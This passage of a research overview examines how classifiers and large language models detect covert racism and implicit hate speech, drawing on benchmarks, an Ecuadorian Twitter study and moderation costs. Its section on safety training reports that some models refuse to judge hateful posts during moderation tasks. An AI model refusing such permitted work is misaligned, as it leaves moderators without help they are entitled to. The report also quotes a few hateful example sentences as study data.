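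Their codebook, the written instructions for labelling, counted a tweet as overtly racist if it contained ethnic slurs, racialised idioms, incitement to violence, or insults that mentioned Indigenous identity. It described five forms of covert racism:

- denying that Indigenous people are different from anyone else, or that a particular person is really Indigenous
- attacking their abilities
- treating them as children
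- portraying them as dirty, literally or metaphorically
- "ventriloquism", which means portraying them as puppets of someone else

Some examples of covert racism are hard to separate from ordinary political argument. One tweet, given as an example of treating Indigenous people as children, accuses a protest leader of using them for personal benefit. People make the same accusation against trade unions and political parties. The tweet fits the definition of covert racism only if the reader takes it to imply that Indigenous people cannot think for themselves.

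Two coders practised on two batches of 500 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then independently labelled 2,750 more, with high agreement. The researchers counted a tweet as racist only if both coders did, so some tweets in the non-racist class were probably borderline cases that one coder had considered racist. The final set of 3,723 tweets contained 2,187 non-racist, 1,035 covertly racist and 501 overtly racist ones.

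The researchers then adapted XLM-R to Ecuadorian Twitter. Its vocabulary lacked several local insults and contained one local slur only as an ordinary Portuguese word with the same spelling. They added 20 terms, initially giving each one the average vector of similar insults. They then trained the model on 1.7 million unlabelled tweets to adjust those vectors to how Ecuadorians use the terms. Many of these tweets were presumably harmless, because the researchers had found them by searching for five terms that included the ordinary word for "Indigenous", although they describe the tweets at one point as racist. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the labelled tweets.

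### How well it worked

To test each model, the researchers split the labelled tweets into ten parts, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They ran the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results.

| Model | Word representation | F1, covert | F1, overt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Word counts | 0.41 | 0.75 |
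| SVM | Word counts | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Neural network (CNN) with Word2Vec | Fixed vectors | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Neural network (Bi-LSTM) with GloVe | Fixed vectors | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| XLM-R | Contextual | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Adapted XLM-R | Contextual | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The choice of model made little difference for overt racism, where the SVM did slightly better than the unadapted XLM-R, but it made a large difference for covert racism. Logistic regression found 30 percent of the covert tweets, while the adapted model found 82 percent on average. This is strong evidence that covert racism depends more on how words combine than on which words occur.

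The benefit of the adaptation is less certain. The researchers chose the 20 terms partly from what they learned while labelling the tweets they later used for testing. The 1.7 million unlabelled tweets came from an overlapping period and may have included some of the test tweets, though without their labels. Both could have made the adapted model look somewhat better than it would on new tweets.

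The study also reports conflicting recall figures for covert racism without explaining why. It breaks down the adapted model's results on 386 tweets, 86 of which were covertly racist. The model labelled 53 of these correctly, 26 as non-racist and 7 as overtly racist. That is a recall of 62 percent, 20 points below the average in the table of scores. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap with 86 tweets. The researchers sometimes treat the rows of the breakdown as the columns in their discussion, but swapping them only raises recall to 63 percent. For overt racism, recall is similar in the breakdown and the table, at 80 and 83 percent. The F1 score of 0.81 for covert racism may therefore be too high.

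The researchers also ran the model on 143,733 tweets from the strike and checked a sample by hand. Of the 133 tweets it labeled covertly racist, 40 (30 percent) were not racist at all, compared with 17 percent of those it labeled overtly racist. Only one of the 215 tweets it labeled non-racist was covertly racist. This is encouraging, but at that rate the model would have missed about 740 covertly racist tweets among the almost 160,000 it labeled non-racist in the full strike data. Because the sample is small, the true number could be several times higher.

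### What the classifier found on Ecuadorian Twitter

Covert racism was far more common than overt racism. In the strike data, the model labelled 7,312 tweets covertly racist and 1,436 overtly racist, a ratio of about five to one. In a second collection of tweets mentioning Indigenous people from 2018 to 2021, the ratio was a little over four to one. The printed total for this collection is smaller than the sum of its parts, but the ratio doesn't depend on the total.

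If the error rates from the hand-checked sample apply to all the strike tweets, there were still more than four covert tweets for every overt one. Twitter may have deleted some overt tweets before the researchers collected them, which would inflate this ratio, but the researchers describe Twitter's detection of Spanish hate speech as rather lax.

Verified accounts, which then belonged mostly to news outlets and officials, neither wrote nor retweeted overtly racist tweets. Less prominent users wrote most of them. Spanish parties and their followers showed a similar division, and here the researchers measured it across a whole conversation. But overt racism made up less than 1 percent of the strike tweets, so a small group of verified accounts might have posted little of it anyway.

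The researchers consider some public figures' tweets covertly racist, including one in which Lenín Moreno, then president of Ecuador, urged Indigenous leaders to keep away from "false leaders" and "indigenous terrorism". They see it as part of a tradition of portraying Indigenous people as unclean. A supporter of Moreno could answer that the tweet condemned only particular leaders.

The model's errors mattered most in small groups. Users in the pro-Indigenous community appeared to account for 21 percent of all retweets of overtly racist content. The researchers discovered only by reading the tweets that almost the entire result was a mistake, since 58.5 percent of that content came from users they had assigned to the wrong community and another 35.5 percent from tweets the model had misclassified.

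### Latent Hatred and later scores

Researchers usually compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled posts. One of the main benchmarks for implicit hate is Latent Hatred, a 2021 dataset that ElSherief and colleagues built from the tweets of American hate groups. Online workers picked out the implicitly hateful tweets, and trained assistants sorted them into the six types. Inferiority, irony and threats were rare, so the team added more examples of them, bringing the total to 6,346.

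The best SVM had an F1 score of 0.64 at separating implicit hate from harmless tweets. BERT scored 0.69, or 0.70 with extra training examples made by machine translation. Naming the type of hate was harder, and the best score was 0.59. Adding facts from Wikidata, a public database, about the people and groups mentioned in a tweet did not help.

BERT missed 36 percent of the incitement tweets and 30 percent of the grievance tweets, but only 9 percent of the ironic ones and 6 percent of the threats. The team had added extra tweets of some types, including irony and threats, and had used another BERT model to find some of them. Tweets found that way are probably easier for BERT, so the low miss rate for irony doesn't show that irony is easy to detect.

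ElSherief and colleagues also read 100 hateful tweets that the classifier had missed. Fifteen contained coded symbols, and a quarter depended on how the writer framed a person or group, as in a headline about "three Muslims convicted". A news agency could publish the same headline, so a classifier that reads only the text has no good way to tell the difference. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) addresses this variety by sorting posts by how much information a reader would need and sending each kind to a different detector. It reports that this is much faster than methods that use an LLM for every post.

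Scores on Latent Hatred have risen slowly. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues fine-tuned newer models, most of them derived from LLMs, that turn a whole text into one vector. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.74 for the hateful tweets, about four points above the 2021 result, although the test sets are not identical. Many papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. The same classifier's macro-F1 was 0.82, higher because harmless tweets were more numerous and it recognised them more reliably.

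Some of the remaining errors may be labelling mistakes. Cheremetiev and colleagues found that the classifier had confidently classified some tweets labelled harmless as hateful, and they thought some of these were obviously hateful. Many studies also pay little attention to implicit hate. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 detection studies from 2017 to 2025, of which only 30.4 percent fully addressed implicit hate.

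### Slurs and group names as shortcuts

A classifier learns whatever features separate the labelled examples, even if those features have little to do with racism. Early datasets encouraged classifiers to depend on slurs. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) describes a dataset made by searching Twitter for terms on a list of hate words and having workers label about 25,000 of the results. Only 5 percent counted as hate speech. All the tweets contained a listed term, so a classifier trained on them had little opportunity to learn to recognise hate expressed in ordinary words.

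One such classifier, HateSonar, scored only 0.44 on Latent Hatred. ElSherief and colleagues had used HateSonar to remove tweets it classified as offensive before they labelled the rest. This made the test harder for HateSonar, because the benchmark was less likely to include tweets it could easily detect.

A classifier may also treat a group's name as evidence of hate, because words such as "Jews" and "Black" occur often in hateful training posts. It then flags harmless posts about the group and may miss hateful posts that don't name it, such as a claim that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. ElSherief and colleagues found that their own models wrongly flagged tweets containing group names.

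Commercial products have the same weakness. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to moderation services from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on group names to predict hate. All of them missed implicit hate, and they wrongly flagged posts that argued against hate.

More recent classifiers still use these shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) measured how much different kinds of words affected two classifiers trained on online comments. Religious words changed the predicted probability by about 43 percentage points, and words related to racism by almost 50. Insults such as "idiot", which a covertly racist post may not contain, had an even larger effect, about 66 points.

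Cheremetiev and colleagues gave one of their classifiers a short sentence calling a group stupid and changed only the group. The classifier estimated the probability of hate at 0.69 for Jews, 0.65 for Black people, 0.53 for white people and 0.41 for an unspecified "they". A sentence calling Muslims superior scored 0.71, slightly higher than one calling them stupid. The test used only a few invented sentences, but the classifier also tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration and Jewish people.

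The Ecuador classifier made a similar mistake. Some tweets mentioned CONAIE, the Indigenous confederation, and contained insults with no clear target. The model treated the insults as attacks on Indigenous people.

### Why accuracy falls on new data

A shortcut that works in one dataset may fail in another. Yin and Zubiaga reviewed studies that trained classifiers on one hate speech dataset and tested them on another. Several older models lost about 30 points of macro-F1, and BERT lost between 2 and 30. Peculiarities of the data sometimes caused the drop. Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that one person had written 90 percent of the racist tweets in a hate speech dataset. A classifier could do well on those data by recognising that person's style.

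In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, Muhamad and Sari (2026) trained BERT on Latent Hatred and tested it on two other datasets. SBIC is a set of social media posts that people rated for offensiveness, and DynaHate is a set of examples that people wrote to fool a classifier. The table compares their results with those of Cheremetiev and colleagues, who tested NV-Embed, a model at least about twenty times larger. They also used ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities. All scores are macro-F1 out of 100.

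| Test data | BERT trained on Latent Hatred | NV-Embed trained on Latent Hatred | NV-Embed trained on the same dataset as the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 77.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| SBIC | 56.9 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| DynaHate | 53.3 | 72.6 | 90.4 |
| ToxiGen | Not tested | 84.8 | 86.7 |

On DynaHate, BERT was barely better than random guessing, which would score about 50. NV-Embed did much better, so larger models have reduced the problem considerably. But it still scored 18 points lower on DynaHate than when it was trained on that dataset. Part of the difference comes from the datasets' definitions, since a post can be offensive enough to count in SBIC without being implicit hate. Better training methods help somewhat. Muhamad and Sari trained BERT to place each hateful post close to a plain statement of its implied meaning and away from similar-looking harmless posts. This raised its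 scores to 61.4 on SBIC and 59.2 on DynaHate.

These results suggest that the Ecuador classifier would need new labelled data before anyone used it in countries such as Peru or Bolivia, where the insults and stereotypes may differ. Dávila Gordillo and colleagues expect other researchers to write a codebook for their own country, and warn that racist language changes over time.

### False alarms when covert posts are rare

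As in the "skype" example, even a classifier that keeps its accuracy can have low precision if few posts are racist. Suppose that 4 percent of 100,000 posts are covertly racist, roughly the share the Ecuador model flagged during the strike. A classifier with a recall of 80 percent that wrongly flags 5 percent of the other posts would flag 3,200 covertly racist posts and 4,800 others, a precision of 40 percent.

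- It finds 80 percent of the 4,000 covert posts, or 3,200.
- It wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 96,000 posts, or 4,800.
- Its precision is 3,200 ÷ 8,000, or 40 percent.

Three in five flagged posts would be false alarms. In the Ecuador training data, where 28 percent of tweets were covertly racist, the same classifier would be right about 86 percent of the tweets it flagged. A test on data with many racist examples can therefore be very misleading about how a classifier would perform on a platform.

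The adapted Ecuador model did better than this example on the strike tweets. About 70 percent of the tweets it flagged as covertly racist were racist, which implies that it wrongly flagged only about 1.4 percent of the non-racist strike tweets. On the 386 test tweets, it wrongly flagged 10 percent of the non-racist ones as covertly racist. The rate was probably lower for the strike tweets because many of them had nothing to do with Indigenous people and were easy to dismiss, while the researchers had chosen test tweets that mentioned Indigenous people. A moderator who screened only posts about a minority should expect a false-alarm rate closer to 10 percent.

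On Twitter as a whole, hate of any kind is much rarer than in these examples. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. An average of 0.7 percent were hateful. They also measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all possible thresholds for flagging a post. It was 87 percent on short test sentences, 40 percent on academic datasets and only 9 percent on the real tweets. Many false alarms were rude tweets that attacked no protected group.

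A larger audit of the same day's tweets used the definition in Twitter's rules and found that 0.29 percent were hateful. At that rate, the classifier in the example would find 232 hateful posts and wrongly flag almost 5,000 others. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages studied.

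The classifiers were more useful for deciding what people should read first. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent with the highest scores, so in a collection of 100,000 tweets, moderators could read 3,200 and find roughly 145 of the 290 hateful ones. The annotators recorded whether a tweet was hateful or violent and whom it targeted, but not whether the hate was covert. Covert posts probably score lower than slurs and threats, so moderators who read only the highest-scoring tweets would miss more of them.

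## How well large language models read coded posts

Large language models (LLMs) recognise many documented codes and can explain in plain language what a post implies, which keyword filters and trained classifiers can't do. They are less reliable with unfamiliar metaphors and with posts whose meaning depends on who wrote them and where. They also flag harmless posts, and different models often disagree about the same text. Most of the detailed tests used models released between 2022 and 2024. Newer models do very well on short test sentences, but GPT-5.1 produced a great many false alarms when tested on ordinary tweets.

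### What an LLM adds, and what a single post leaves out

Developers train an LLM on a large share of the public internet, which includes articles that explain dog whistles and probably some of the forums where people use them. The model may therefore associate "cosmopolitan" with antisemitism without any labelled examples. It can also write out what a post implies, so a moderator who was unsure about the tweet telling an Indigenous organisation in Ecuador to educate its people could ask it what the tweet assumes about those people.

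A model's explanation of its verdict gives the moderator something to check, but it may not be the reason the model reached that verdict. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) cites research showing that models' explanations often differ from the computations that produced their answers.

An LLM given only the text of a post also lacks information that a human reader might have, such as who wrote it, its thread and any attached image. It may not have learned the local history behind a remark, such as the old stereotype that makes the Ecuadorian carnival tweet an insult.

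A moderator can supply some of the missing context, and it can make a large difference. For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic one. They asked Llama 3.3, an LLM from Meta, to define terms that members use among themselves, and sociologists who specialise in these groups checked the definitions. For the Incels terms, 44.7 percent of the definitions were correct when the model had no context, and 90.3 percent were correct when it had ten posts containing the term. The instructions given with the posts also named the forum and its ideology, so the posts may not account for all of the improvement.

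Context can also lead a model to mistake ordinary words for codes. In another test, seven LLMs judged whether a word belonged to a forum's private vocabulary. Example posts generally helped them find more of the genuine terms but lowered their precision. The best F1 score was 0.80 for Incels and 0.64 for Stormfront, whose vocabulary is more relevant to racism. Incels members build many of their terms from the same few word parts, which makes new ones easier to recognise.

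A wrong explanation can also look convincing. Given a Stormfront post with two Ku Klux Klan abbreviations, Llama correctly expanded the first, a greeting, but made up a plausible expansion for the second.

### GPT-3 and the dog-whistle glossary

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the list of dog whistles that Sasse and colleagues used to test discovery programs. It has 340 entries, mostly from the United States, each with an explanation of the covert meaning and at least one real example. Antisemitic, racist and transphobic terms are the most common. The list separates formal terms that a politician might use, such as "inner city", from informal ones that originated online.

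Mendelsohn and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, could give the covert meanings of 480 terms and variants. They asked about each one in 12 ways. Some versions of the question began with a definition of a dog whistle. Some asked what the term "secretly" means, and others just asked what it means. One of the researchers read all 5,760 answers and recorded how many contained the covert meaning.

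| Question | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 evidently had much of the necessary knowledge, since it gave the right meaning for 80.3 percent of the dog whistles in response to at least one version of the question. But it seldom did so without a hint. Its answers were also correct much more often for formal terms (56.0 percent) than for informal ones (29.4 percent), perhaps because journalists and academics have written more about politicians' language.

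The main weakness of this test is that every term was a dog whistle, so it didn't measure how often GPT-3 would invent a secret meaning for an innocent word. A model that performs well only when told to look for a secret meaning may also find one in innocent words. This matters to moderators because most people who write "cosmopolitan" mean nothing antisemitic by it.

Mendelsohn and colleagues also gave GPT-4 five real messages as a small check. It found and correctly explained "cosmopolitan elite" and "inner city" but had trouble with the other three. One of those three contained "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like a Nazi slogan. GPT-4 concluded that the message was covertly white supremacist but gave a false reason.

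The last experiment tested Perspective API, a Google service that scores how toxic a text is. The researchers created 7,665 sentences by filling the gap in 237 hateful templates with a slur, an ordinary group name or a dog whistle. The sentences with dog whistles scored lowest on average. Those with slurs also scored lower than those with ordinary group names, especially when the slurs were antisemitic. The service may not have recognised the less common slurs as names for a group.

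Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Most readers don't know the codes, so its low scores for coded posts may be accurate for the general public. But they are a poor guide for a moderator who wants to protect the people the codes target.

### Metaphors

A model that recognises every code in a glossary can still miss a new metaphor. *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five general LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large) and specialised moderation models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. Each model received a written policy and had to answer yes or no to whether each text broke it. The test set had 150 explicitly hateful texts, 150 implicitly hateful ones and 150 that expressed hate through a metaphor.

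The models detected explicit hate best and metaphors worst. Every model caught more than 71 percent of the explicit texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught the most metaphors, at 54.6 percent. The specialised models also did much worse on metaphors. The largest version of Google's ShieldGemma did worse overall than the two smaller ones.

However, the metaphors were machine-written, and some may have been unreasonably hard to interpret. One replaces a demand for an all-white America with a wish for a garden where only pure white roses bloom. Three annotators confirmed that each metaphor preserved the hateful meaning, but they had the original statement to compare it with, and the models did not. A moderator who saw only the sentence about roses could reasonably think it was about gardening.

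The test also contained no harmless texts. A model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100 percent, so the results measure recall but not precision.

Zeng and colleagues then tested the general LLMs in conversation. Each conversation began neutrally, moved through three hateful metaphors and ended with an openly hateful statement. They counted a refusal or a warning at any point as detection. Gemini 1.5 Pro detected the hate in 78 percent of conversations, Claude 3 Opus in 77 percent, GPT-4o in 43 percent, Mistral Large in 40 percent and Llama 3 in 32 percent. When given only the openly hateful statement, all five detected it at least 89 percent of the time.

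The earlier remarks made the models worse at recognising open hate. The models were asked only to take part in these conversations, not to moderate them, so the result is more relevant to chatbots than to a system that checks posts against a policy.

### Matching the method to the post

Posts differ in how much a reader has to know to understand them. FAID, the system presented in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (August 2026), sorts posts into three kinds and handles each kind differently.

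| Kind of post | Example of a hateful post | How FAID judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow: the meaning is on the surface | Black people should go back to the cotton fields | A small model decides alone |
| Targeted: the post alludes to a group or event | The Atlantic is "a big cup of bubble tea" | An LLM explains the allusion, then a small model decides |
| Context-dependent: the background is missing | Look how "brave" she is for wearing that | An LLM infers the background and decides |

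The small model is a version of BERT. It receives definitions of the three kinds, followed by a post and a sentence with a missing word, and the word it predicts determines the post's category. The researchers trained it with only five examples of each kind.

For a targeted post, an LLM (GPT-4 for English, DeepSeek-V3 for Chinese) writes an explanation without being told whether the post might be hateful. The small model then judges the post and explanation together. To improve the small model, the researchers had several versions of it label the unlabelled test posts, then trained the final version on the labels they agreed on. A platform that has to judge posts as they arrive couldn't do this in the same way.

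To judge a new post whose meaning depends on context, the LLM follows a "playbook" of rules for working out the likely background. Four LLM agents write the playbook beforehand by going through ten labelled posts. One judges each post, a second reviews the first agent's reasoning, a third revises the rules, and a fourth rejects changes that fit only that post.

The table shows the accuracy of three methods on two English and two Chinese datasets. DuPL, another LLM-based method, looks for potentially hateful elements in a post and has the LLM generate arguments about them.

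| Dataset | GPT-4 alone | DuPL | FAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC (English) | 75.4% | 79.6% | 82.3% |
| Latent Hatred (English) | 64.5% | 66.9% | 69.6% |
| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 71.9% | 74.0% | 74.7% |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 82.9% | 80.4% | 91.3% |

FAID had the highest accuracy on all four, but DuPL had a higher F1 score on Latent Hatred (0.74 compared with 0.71). That is about the same as the best trained classifier that Cheremetiev and colleagues tested on Latent Hatred, although the test sets differ. FAID needs far fewer labelled examples, which is an advantage in a language or country that has no dataset. The comparison was less fair to trained classifiers, which had at most 800 labelled posts each but normally learn from thousands.

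A post whose meaning is obvious to a person can still be difficult for a small model. In Latent Hatred, FAID judged 63.7 percent of the shallow posts correctly, compared with 81.2 percent of the targeted posts and 68.1 percent of the context-dependent ones. When the researchers sent the shallow posts to the LLM with the playbook instead, accuracy rose to 71.0 percent. This change also improved accuracy on SBIC and State_ToxiCN, but not on ProsCons. Using FAID is therefore faster but loses some accuracy.

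FAID also has to infer missing background because it never receives the thread. It failed to recognise "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" as a hateful allusion to persecution. A person who didn't know who wrote that to whom might make the same mistake. The bubble tea post is even less clear. The researchers suggest it may allude to enslaved people thrown overboard, or to milk dumped during the Great Depression. A moderator who couldn't tell which would have little reason to remove the post.

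The LLMs in these comparisons are old (GPT-4 dates from 2023), and the best current models are far more capable. But newer models don't always improve the result. Replacing GPT-4 with Gemini 2.5 reduced FAID's accuracy on Latent Hatred from 69.6 to 61.5 percent.

### Tests of more recent models

In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English sentences designed to expose particular weaknesses. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, ranged from 95.3 to 96.6 percent.

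These scores are excellent, but most of the sentences are much more direct than coded posts. Performance on ordinary tweets can be very different. Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 in their audit of Twitter, without giving it any labelled examples. It found a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision.

The rarity of hate explains much of this, as it does with trained classifiers. At the rate of hate found in the audit, even if a model correctly judged 95 percent of hateful tweets and 95 percent of harmless ones, only 5 percent of the tweets it flagged would be hateful.

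A clearer definition of hate speech doesn't always help LLMs detect it. In the bachelor's thesis *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) gave two small LLMs from 2024 seven definitions taken from platform policies, laws and academic theories. Overall performance changed little, and posts that depended on context remained difficult under all seven.

Giving a model a definition of hate speech can make its detection worse. Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group they named. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about immigrants 2.9 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap grew to 6.7 points when they gave the model HateCheck's definition, which lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. The model's explanation was that immigrants were not on the list.

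Anti-immigrant posts are a large part of the covert racism on far-right pages, so a platform that used such a definition could miss much of it. Some of these cases are also disputable. Hy4 classified a sentence saying that more immigrants in government would "ruin our country" as legitimate political comment. HateCheck labels it hateful, but people who draw the line between prejudice and opinion in different places would probably disagree about it.

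Developers train most LLMs to avoid producing harmful text. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that models with strong safety training recognised hate more accurately than "uncensored" models without it. They asked the models to judge posts while playing people with various political views. On the researchers' strict measure of accuracy, the safety-trained models scored 69.0 percent and the uncensored ones scored 64.1 percent.

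Safety training can also make a model refuse to judge a hateful post. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, gave eight open models a moderation policy and tried different instructions. Guiding the models through the relevant questions step by step improved performance and reduced refusals in all eight. Refusals are probably most common for openly hateful posts, many of which a keyword filter could catch instead.

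### Harmless posts that models flag

LLMs make some of the same mistakes as the commercial moderation services that Hartmann and colleagues audited. Wang and Song found that MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. Its explanations mentioned the quotation but still cited the quoted words as the problem.

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless sentences about Black people, but at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, which HateCheck includes only for some groups, so the gap overstates how strongly GLM reacts to the word "Black". When Wang and Song compared identical sentences, GLM's excess error rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. Removing posts that contain reclaimed slurs would still mainly affect the people those slurs target.

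Rudeness is another common cause of false alarms. All four models labelled insults such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech, although such insults don't attack anyone for belonging to a group. Among the 0.5 percent of tweets that trained classifiers scored highest in Tonneau and colleagues' audit, 38 percent were offensive but not hateful. FAID's small model labelled a Chinese comment hateful because the comment praised a video game player in crude language. These errors particularly matter for covert racism, because a model that reacts to profanity may flag a friendly but vulgar post and miss a politely worded stereotype.

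A moderator might try to avoid such errors by having a person review only the cases where the model reports low confidence. This would work better with DeepSeek and GLM, whose stated confidence was a good guide to whether they were right, than with MiniMax, which gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84 percent of its mistakes.

### When models disagree

Al Jazeera reported in June 2026 that AI models vary widely in how they identify hate speech (republished by Dominican Republic Post as *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?*, 2026). *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), the study behind the article, tested moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective API.

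Fasching and Lelkes built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful, neutral or positive phrase. Some of the hateful sentences also incited hostility or harm. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For the sentences about Asian people, the averages ranged from 0.63 to 0.999. Scores were more consistent for race, gender and sexual orientation than for class, education or special interests.

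The scores differ partly because the systems use different scales. OpenAI's moderation service appeared to flag posts that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's those above about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 would lead only OpenAI's service to flag a post. Fasching and Lelkes also included groups such as "woke people", which many definitions of hate speech don't protect, so some disagreement about them is legitimate.

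The systems differed more clearly in how they treated positive sentences. When a positive sentence referred to a racial group by a slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave it a score of at least 0.85, while OpenAI's moderation service gave it 0.14 or less. Claude reacted mainly to the slur, and OpenAI's service mainly to the friendly wording. Either approach is defensible, but a platform that switched between them would change what its users could write without changing its rules.

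Mistral's service gave a sentence praising white nationalists a hate score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes treat the high score as a false positive. However, ElSherief and colleagues count praise for hate groups as implicit hate, and by that standard Mistral's service was right. The sentence contains no slur, so a model that relies on its positive wording can get it wrong.

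The study gives only indirect evidence about covert racism. Most of its hateful sentences are blunt, and the researchers acknowledge that these sentences can't reproduce coded language or subtle cultural references. Disagreement could well be greater on coded posts, but these data don't show that.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, examined how scores for implicit hate change when only the group changes. In their example, a model rated the probability that a sentence was hateful at 0.88 when the group was Black people, 0.82 for immigrants and 0.69 for white people. They then told the model to judge the message without regard to the group and to keep the scores within 0.02 of one another. The scores became 0.72, 0.73 and 0.71, but their similarity mainly shows that the model followed the second instruction.

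Posts that differ only in the group they target shouldn't always get the same score. A joke about cleanliness repeats an old insult if it targets Indigenous Ecuadorians, but not if it targets lawyers. A model that ignored the group would lose information it needs to recognise covert racism.

### The cost of using an LLM at platform scale

Only 44.6 percent of the 56 detection studies in the review that Vergani summarises reported any information about how much computing their methods required. The FAID paper measured the time per post. The small model took about 0.03 to 0.04 seconds. FAID as a whole averaged 1.84 seconds on SBIC and 3.57 on ProsCons, while DuPL took 6.40 and 5.33 seconds. FAID made about 0.7 LLM calls per post, and DuPL made 2.47.

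Twitter users published 375 million public tweets on the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied, or about 4,340 per second. The number of tweets a system would have to process at once is the number arriving per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes:

| Method | Seconds per post | Posts in progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| FAID's small model | 0.03–0.04 | 130–174 |
| FAID, average on SBIC | 1.84 | About 8,000 |
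| DuPL, average on SBIC | 6.40 | About 27,800 |

These figures show that using an LLM for every post takes far more computing than using a small model. They don't show how many machines are needed, because one server can process many posts at once and the LLM times include the delay in sending a request over the internet. A delay of a few seconds matters less, since a post might stay online for years.

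Running an LLM on every tweet would be expensive, but a large company could afford it. If one LLM call cost a hundredth of a cent, one call per tweet would cost $37,500 a day, or about $14 million a year. DuPL's 2.47 calls per tweet would cost about $34 million a year.

False alarms could cost much more if people have to check them. If the model wrongly flagged 1 percent of the tweets, moderators would have to read 3.75 million extra tweets a day. At 30 seconds each and $20 an hour, the wage that Tonneau and colleagues assumed, this would cost about $625,000 a day, or $228 million a year. A more expensive model that made fewer mistakes could therefore save money.

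A platform could instead use a classifier that needs little computing power to choose which posts to send to the LLM. If it sent only the highest-scoring 3.2 percent, the LLM would have to read 12 million tweets a day instead of 375 million. But as with human review, that cutoff misses about half of the hateful tweets, and probably a larger share of the covert ones, for which the LLM is most useful.

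FAID partly avoids this problem because it sorts posts by how much background they require, not by how hateful they seem. It might also need fewer LLM calls on a real platform than in the tests, since most ordinary posts are plain and harmless. However, its sorting was only 85 percent accurate on Latent Hatred, and a coded post misclassified as plain goes only to the small model.

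## Why people disagree about which posts are covertly racist

Researchers use human labels to train classifiers and to score every kind of detector. When people disagree about which posts are covertly racist, a detector's score depends partly on whose labels the researchers used. In one large test, people agreed less about whether hate was implicit than about whether a post was hateful. Annotators' beliefs about racism seem to explain more of the disagreement than their race or gender does. Training annotators on a detailed codebook can remove most of the disagreement, but agreement does not show that the labels are right.

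### How Cohen's kappa works

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, label the same 100 posts:

| | Ben: racist | Ben: not racist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: racist | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ana: not racist | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 posts, but some of that agreement would occur by luck. Each of them calls 30 percent of the posts racist. If they had labelled at random at that rate, they would both have said "racist" for 9 percent of the posts (0.3 × 0.3) and "not racist" for 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7), so they would have agreed on 58 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa compares their agreement beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

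kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Kappa matters most when racist posts are rare. If Ana and Ben each flagged 6 posts out of 100, with 2 in common, they would agree on 92 posts, but kappa would be just 0.29.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked online workers whether tweets could offend anyone, and whether the tweets offended the workers themselves. Pairs of workers agreed 76 percent of the time on the first question and 74 percent on the second, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Workers were much less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally, so more of their agreement on that question could be due to chance.

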